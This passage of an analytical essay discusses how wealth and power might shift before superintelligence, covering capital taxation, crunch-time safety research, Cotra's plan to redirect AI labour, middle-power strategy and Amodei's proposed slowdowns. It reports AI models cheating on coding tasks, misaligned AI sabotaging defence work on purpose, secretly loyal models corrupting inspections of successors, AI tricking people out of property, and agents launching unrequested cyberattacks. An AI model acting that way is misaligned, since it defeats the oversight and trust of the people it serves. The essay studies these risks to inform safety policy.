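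Moving capital abroad would be the obvious way to escape a tax on it. Building the next factory in another country has much the same effect as moving an existing one. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If capital earns 5 per cent a year and the investor puts all new money into the other country, the holdings there become twice as large as those in the high-tax country in about a decade. If capital earns 100 per cent, this takes no more than a year. With robots, owners would also need no local workforce, so they could build almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or in space. Taxing them would therefore require cooperation between countries, each of which would gain by attracting the others' capital, and Trammell and Patel see no obvious solution.

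There is also less reason to expect redistribution once the state no longer needs workers and soldiers who could strike or refuse orders. Trammell and Patel reply that people the economy no longer needs might still have real power if they could do enough damage to demand a say. That seems a dangerous foundation for democracy, though Trammell and Patel hope it would not require the power to cripple the world.

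All this makes money less secure than influence over the state for someone trying to gain power before superintelligence. Expropriation transfers power from owners to whoever controls the government, and a new law could take everything a billionaire owns.

### If AI ignores property rights

Taxes and new industries would change who ranked highest, but a misaligned superintelligence, one that pursues aims people don't want, could make the whole ranking meaningless. The essay *on owning galaxies* argues that property always depends on someone's power to defend it. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they had the stronger army. A superintelligence would be stronger than any court or police force, so it could ignore a share certificate if it chose to. It could also trick people into signing their property away legally. Several such AIs might respect one another's property, but their agreements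 would not include people.

The essay adds that a benevolent superintelligence might not preserve old fortunes either. One that cared about everyone's welfare would have little reason to protect whatever distribution of wealth existed when it was switched on.

Scott Alexander agreed in the comments that nobody keeps anything if AI is misaligned, but he defended a case between these two. AI companies try to train their models to follow a written specification, which tells them to help users and obey the law, like a good remote employee. He doubts that companies will have much time to change this approach between building AI of that kind and reaching superintelligence. If the approach works, governments and companies will ask obedient AI for advice, and the new order will grow out of the old one, with money still in use. The people in charge would mostly be rich and have little wish to change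 that.

Other commenters objected that current models cheat on programming tasks, which suggests that they haven't absorbed their specifications. Alexander accepted that no existing method is reliable enough, but argued that if humanity survives, somebody will have found one that is, and it could well be this one. He also thought it would be very hard for a chief executive to secretly make the AI serve him personally, because the executive would need a loyal and extremely competent team to alter every important model over several months without anyone reporting it. One reader answered that a whole company might instead turn its AI against the rest of the world, so nobody would have to conspire against colleagues. Alexander's argument is therefore better evidence that one person would struggle to take everything than that existing property is safe.

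In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander describes futures in which a few oligarchs capture everything as a "tiny shoreline" between total annihilation and unlimited plenty. He thinks ordinary people would be fine even in those futures, because some of the rich would give a little away. He notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged 10 per cent of his wealth to the less fortunate, and jokes that the worst case is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

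That may be a good reason not to worry about poverty, but it has little bearing on power. Someone who lives comfortably on a donated moon may have no say in who governs it. Early gains could also matter in many futures without oligarchs, since a country that kept its laws and markets would probably keep many of its existing owners and officials too.

The risk of misalignment still lowers the value of every early gain. If someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will disregard all human claims, doubling their property before the singularity has half the expected value it otherwise would. The same discount applies to their rivals' gains, so it doesn't change who is ahead if things go well.

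### What keeps its value

Some of what people gain in the last year would survive these changes much better than the rest.

| Asset | Why it might last | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Control of AI systems | Whoever directs the AI also directs its work | A rival's better system, or AI that stops obeying |
| Computing power | AI needs chips to run | Newer chips |
| Land and energy sites | Factories and solar farms need space | Taxes or seizure, since owners can't move land |
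| Armed force | It protects everything else | Better weapons |
| Public office | Terms last for years, and voters may still want human leaders | AI owners who ignore the government |
| Company shares | Their value can grow with the economy | New competitors, taxes or managers who ignore shareholders |
| Cash and bonds | They can buy other assets before prices change | Inflation, or growth that leaves fixed sums behind |
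| Reputation and contacts | People may still prefer someone they know | AI advisers who are more useful |
| Skilled staff | They may know things that nobody has written down | AI that does their jobs better |

Control of AI ranks first because its holder could use it to acquire most other forms of power. A fixed sum of money quickly becomes a smaller share of a fast-growing economy. If the economy grows a thousandfold and prices stay the same, $10 million in cash will be the same share of it as $10,000 is today.

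Land might take a long time to pay off. Natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income, though Trammell and Patel expect this to approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the planet. Ordinary houses look like a worse investment than land, because most of their value comes from the building or from being near other people. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Homes and other real estate make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, so many of them would hold the wrong kind of capital when the singularity begins.

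Most of the policy institute's gains are in the last two rows. Five effective years of work have given it a better reputation, more contacts and a well-trained staff, but these help much less once every minister has a superintelligent adviser. The candidates it trained may still be in office, and its endowment may hold shares that grow with the economy. A law it helped to pass could matter for longer than either, as long as whoever controls the AI still obeys the law.

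## Using the period well and guarding against its abuse

A law may outlast most of the policy institute's other gains in the last year, but it also takes longer to win than most of them. The institute therefore has to decide what to start now and what to leave until AI can do more of the work.

### Acting now or waiting

An hour's work at 5x uplift produces as much as five hours today, but the institute can't save its working hours for later. To benefit from waiting, it can only save money and choose the order of its jobs.

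Suppose superintelligence is two years away, and the institute will have 1x uplift in the first year and 5x in the second. It has a year of drafting to do, which AI will speed up, and a year of getting to know officials, which AI won't. If the staff draft first, they finish both jobs on the last day. If they get to know the officials first, the drafting takes only about ten weeks of the second year, and they can do another four years' worth of drafting in the time left.

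Hiring early helps in the same way. If someone spends six months training two recruits before the last year begins, the trainer loses half an effective year of work, and the recruits then do ten effective years of work between them at 5x uplift. If the training starts when the last year does, the trainer loses 2.5 effective years and the recruits do only five.

Building trust, gaining access and passing laws also take calendar time. A minister is more likely to take a call from someone who has given good advice for three years, and an institute that wants computing power in the last year may have to reserve it long before.

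The other danger in waiting is that the chance to influence events may end before uplift arrives. If p is the probability of that, and u is the uplift the institute would otherwise have, then an hour's worth of work put off until later is worth u(1 − p) on average. Waiting is better if

p < 1 − 1/u

The institute should put off a job that AI will speed up 5 times unless it thinks the risk of being too late is above 80 per cent. If AI will speed the job up only 1.2 times, a 17 per cent risk is enough to justify starting now.

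That risk could be high well before superintelligence. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people who want to reduce the risks of AI should plan around the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to do so. He thinks this could come years before AI takes over. In one of his examples, a developer still has its superhuman AI under control, but nobody knows how to align it, and rivals who don't believe in the danger will soon have their own. In another, weak AI systems earn so much money that slowing them down has become politically impossible. In a third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made politics so tribal that no government will take a warning seriously.

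Influence might also fade over several years. For example, if the output of an hour's work doubles every year but the effect of each piece of output halves every six months, an hour of work a year from now will achieve half as much as an hour today.

### Crunch time and endgame safety

AI safety researchers face the same choice, since AI could speed up their work too. Many of them call the short period before developers deploy dangerously powerful models "crunch time". The online post *Slowing AI* argues that extra time is generally more valuable then than earlier. Researchers will have stronger models to help them, they will know more about the kind of system they have to make safe, and governments will be trying to act. Developers can also spend the extra resources needed to make a dangerous model safe, known as the "alignment tax", only once that model exists. But many more people will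 be trying to influence AI by then, and events may move very fast. The post gives no numbers and says the difference is unclear even for particular goals.

It also warns that a leading laboratory can use up its lead only once. If it slows down now and its rivals don't, it can't slow down later without falling behind. A temporary ban on the largest training runs would use up the lead, because smaller laboratories could carry on and catch up. Making computing power more expensive would slow everyone by about the same amount.

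Some safety work has to wait for the endgame, because nobody can test code that doesn't exist yet. In *"Endgame Safety" for AGI*, Steven Byrnes accepts this but argues that it justifies neither rushing to the endgame nor moving money from today's research to research done then. He compares rushing ahead so that this work can begin to having every safety researcher hibernate for several years and then go back to work, when they could have been working all along. Researchers in the endgame will know more, he says, but they will also be in a desperate hurry, because somebody less careful may deploy AGI first.

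Byrnes thinks researchers will lack calendar time. New concepts can take years to work out, however many researchers there are. Persuading everyone else can take years more, and he suggests that evolution and plate tectonics won general acceptance partly because their opponents died. People also need time to build and debug tools, and to train new staff when a field hires very quickly. If researchers discover in the last few months that a whole approach to AI is unsafe, nobody will have time to start again.

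AI may shorten some of these delays, for instance by writing the tools and teaching the newcomers. It would probably do less to speed up agreement, since people in the persuasion experiments quickly drifted back towards their old opinions.

A reader gave Byrnes a better argument for reaching the endgame soon. If AI does most of the research in the years before AGI, the share that goes to alignment matters a lot. With three leading developers, one of them focused on safety, that share might be about a third. If five more developers with less interest in safety catch up over the next two years, it might fall to an eighth. The reader conceded that the argument works only if early AI can produce useful new ideas about alignment and people can trust it with the work. Even then, the argument seems to support keeping careful developers ahead more than it supports hurrying everyone.

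### Cotra's plan for redirecting AI labour

Ajeya Cotra, who advised the funder Coefficient Giving before joining METR, described a plan for crunch time in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025. Once AI is speeding up AI research, companies will by default use almost all their AI labour to make better AI. Cotra wants them to move much of it to protective work.

The first job would be to align each generation of AI, so that it is honest and helps people control the next. AI could also find and repair security holes in power grids and weapons systems before attackers find them. It could help detect new viruses, develop treatments and manufacture protective equipment. And it could improve collective decisions by helping people negotiate, find out what is true and identify policies most of them could accept.

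OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include something like this in their safety plans. Funders could do it too. More than 80 per cent of Coefficient Giving's grant money was going to salaries when Cotra spoke, and she thought that in a few years most of it might go to access to AI or rented chips.

She had two reasons for concentrating on crunch time, although AI can already do some of this work. First, there may be only about 12 months left by then, so the work will be urgent. Second, AI that is good at AI research could help build models good at biodefence or moral philosophy, areas that companies might otherwise neglect.

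The plan needs at least six months to a year in which AI is very useful and people can still control it, and somebody has to notice that period approaching. If AI went from ordinary to superintelligent within days or weeks, nobody would have time to redirect anything.

AI might also become very good at AI research while remaining poor at everything else, so a company could spend six months heading for superintelligence with no AI useful for defence. Cotra thinks alignment research is fairly safe from this because much of it resembles ordinary AI research. Policy design, negotiation and philosophy are much further from what companies train their models to do. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* suggests collecting training data and building tests for strategic and philosophical reasoning now, which might make AI good at such reasoning three to six months earlier.

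A misaligned AI might do the work badly on purpose. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, thought this was mainly a problem for alignment research, but Cotra disagreed. An AI that wanted to be able to threaten people with a bioweapon would have a reason to sabotage biodefence, and one that didn't want to be caught would have a reason to keep people confused. Companies could check everything the AI did, but that would slow the work, and if they stopped checking, they might give it the means to take over.

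Even honest AI might produce good plans that nobody could carry out in time. Training an AI to write a convincing proposal is easier than training it to run a year-long project with thousands of people and robots, because the project's results take longer to see. Cotra therefore wants people to start now on slow physical jobs such as stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment.

Redirecting labour would also slow AI progress, which would give the protective work longer to run. Greenblatt's formula allows a rough estimate. Suppose AI does all of a company's research, superintelligence is 12 months away, and the company moves a share s of its AI labour to protective work without touching the chips it uses for experiments. The time left, in months, becomes

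T = 12/(1 − s)^0.55

| Share of AI labour moved | Months until superintelligence | Protective work, in months of the whole AI workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 17.6 | 8.8 |
| 90% | 42.6 | 38 |

Moving nine-tenths of the labour gives about 30 times as much protective work as moving one-tenth. But if only one company did this, any rival less than 30 months behind that didn't slow down would reach superintelligence first. Rob Wiblin notes that no company has committed to redirecting any particular fraction, and that competitive pressure against doing so could be irresistible. Cotra thinks 12 months is too short and hopes for a pause as well. She also thinks the plan makes a pause less all-or-nothing, because companies could keep using their AI while putting less of it into building the next one.

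### A plan for middle powers

Countries without a leading AI company have no such labour to redirect. Forethought has published a plan for them, aimed mainly at democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It predicts that US companies will develop superintelligence and that the United States might then produce 99 per cent of world output. That figure is speculative, since Davidson was unsure whether one country could reach even 90 per cent, but even a much smaller American lead would give allies reason to worry.

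In the first stage, these countries would try to keep as much economic and military strength as they could while AI was improving. Access to the best models matters most. AI needs factories, workers, know-how and trusted brands to create value, and most of these are outside the United States. Suppose AI adds $10 trillion a year to world output, and $7.5 trillion of that comes from businesses outside the United States. If American AI companies keep a fifth of the $7.5 trillion, $6 trillion stays abroad, but only $1.5 trillion does if they keep four-fifths.

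To secure access, middle powers could host data centres in return for guarantees, buy shares in AI companies, support American foreign policy, and use so much AI that cutting them off would be expensive. The author doubts that this would be enough, because a country with no alternative can only ask for access. The alternative would be China, and countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment would have to be willing to sell them to China if the United States refused access. The author admits that this is far outside what politicians would now consider.

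Even if the United States agreed to exchange AI access for chips, it might break the agreement once it had superintelligence. The author suggests that allies could demand "kill switches" to destroy American data centres if this happened. Allies should also build factories, robots and solar panels, and those with nuclear weapons should make sure they could still retaliate after an attack.

These threats are hard to make believable. A country that depends on American troops would lose a great deal by supplying China, and the American government would know that. Also, only a few countries make the essential equipment. One reader asked whether middle powers would stay together or make separate deals with the United States, which would leave most of them with very little to offer.

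If the first stage fails, middle powers would move to the second and ask for a pause in AI development, although the United States might refuse, and a pause would only postpone the problem. They would also demand that superintelligence refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else, and people elsewhere could be rich and free even if their countries no longer mattered much economically.

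On an optimistic view, the United States would give up only the option of conquering its allies, which it doesn't much want. In return, other countries would cooperate and leave its data centres alone. But the author sees a serious difficulty, because the promise is binding only if Americans can't retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it with a stronger one or bomb the data centres it runs on. They would have to hand over military and political power to AI permanently, which might strike them as insane. They also couldn't correct the AI if its makers had made a mistake.

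Other countries would find the promise hard to verify. Inspectors would need to know how developers trained the AI and also whether people and other AI systems could overpower it, which the author compares to predicting who would win a civil war. In a more realistic version, people would hand over control gradually, with no clear point at which they could no longer take it back.

Waiting makes all this harder, because middle powers lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead. The author therefore wants them to start with smaller demands now, such as seeing the specifications for AI that the US government uses and requiring military AI to obey international law. But the author is unsure how good success would be for the world. More strong democracies would make one country's political failure less disastrous, and they might press for a slower race. But more powerful countries could also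 mean more wars, more racing and more places where a bioweapon could originate. Alerting governments to superintelligence might also make it arrive sooner.

### Access, transparency and hidden loyalties

People with no chips to bargain with need rules that stop any one group from getting too far ahead. 80,000 Hours recommends sharing the best AI widely whenever this is safe, and otherwise giving it to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. If a company has 6x uplift and the committee that oversees it has 1.5x, the company's relative uplift is 4x. Giving the committee the same models could bring that close to 1x, if its staff knew how to use them and had enough computing power. But a model that can help a legislature investigate a company might also help someone design a virus.

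Outsiders also need to know what AI exists inside a company and what the company uses it for. Cotra wants companies to publish their highest internal test scores every three months, even for unreleased models. She also wants to know what share of code changes AI has both written and reviewed, and how many higher-level decisions people have left to it. Faster discoveries inside a company would be the clearest warning but would come late. For someone worried about power, how a company uses a model matters as much as what the model can do, since the company could run the same model on drug research or on lobbying.

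Companies resist publishing such things because rivals could learn from them. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks they have not fully kept that promise, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Forethought proposes having an AI read confidential records and reveal only whether a company has kept to an agreement, though both sides would have to trust the AI.

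Checks for hidden loyalties have a similar weakness. If companies use each model to inspect the next, a model that secretly serves one person could approve disloyal successors. Forethought therefore suggests testing whether a secretly loyal model could sabotage the inspection. Good security inside the company would also make it harder for anyone to secretly tamper with training.

At present, employees might notice tampering and could refuse to take part. Forethought proposes a coalition of AI researchers who agree in advance to act together, for example by refusing to join a government project unless its AI obeys US law and won't help anyone seize power. A coalition formed after AI had taken over the research would have little leverage, so the institute should start it early, even if AI could draft the pledge much faster later.

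Measures that stop one group from seizing power can help another do so. Closer government oversight, for example, would make it harder for an AI company but could make it easier for officials. 80,000 Hours also warns that talking about seizures of power may give ambitious people ideas, or start a scramble to act before rivals do. It favours measures that are hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency, over detailed descriptions of how someone might succeed.

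### Slowing development

All these measures would be easier with more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He believed that even "an extra year or two" before models became critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time for alignment research.

In 2023 he had seen little point in a slowdown, because models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside every leading company, having companies in democracies agree on limits, and seeking agreements with authoritarian governments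 where compliance could be verified.

OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all supported Dario Amodei's proposed slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. But Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese suspicion is understandable, because Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that it couldn't overtake the United States during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

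Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made a more specific proposal, asking for a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

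Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), estimated how much time the waiting periods would add. His figures are medians with wide uncertainty. The top row assumes that the law starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that does all AI research | Delay to AI that does nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
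| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He estimated that the six-week training delay would hold back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research would continue in the meantime, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low. Outsiders can't check the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that its products kept appearing on time. The blog accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had mentioned a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

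None of these measures comes close to an extra year or two. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei writes that the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. A two-year slowdown by one company, or by the United States, would therefore use up the whole lead unless others slowed down too. Lifland thinks safety needs many years. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. Research would resume only if China insisted on racing, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. Kokotajlo's "Plan A", which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, would replace the race with about a decade of slower and more open development. Amodei still thinks a complete stop is neither possible nor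 desirable.

A slowdown also gives ambitious people more time. Suppose a general needs eight months to fill an army with AI that obeys him personally. He can't finish if takeoff lasts six months, but he can if it lasts 18. Courts, journalists and rival officers get the same extra year to stop him. An election is more likely to take place before superintelligence arrives, which helps voters who want to remove a government and campaigners who want to manipulate voters.

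Amodei's waiting period might even increase the amount of AI-assisted work people do before superintelligence. It would stop a company from using a new model to build better AI, but not from using it for sales, lobbying or persuasion. Like any stall in AI research, the waiting period would give everyone with access more effective years.

Whether this widens the gap between two actors depends on who has access to the AI tools. If the policy institute stays at 5x and its rival at 1x, an extra year gives the institute five effective years of work and the rival one, so the gap grows by four. If the rival gets the same tools after six months, it does three effective years of work and the gap grows by only two. After that, the two do equal work for as long as the slowdown continues.

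Officials with the power to delay or stop AI development could also abuse it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could stop it. He also expected the established companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. The law Amodei proposes would cover only the leading developers, which partly answers the second complaint, and he wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary decisions. But an agency that could make one company wait longer than another would still have a great deal of power over which company got ahead.

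Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at detecting misuse. This may well prevent some attacks. But if Anthropic's staff keep using those models, their advantage over customers grows for as long as the pause lasts.
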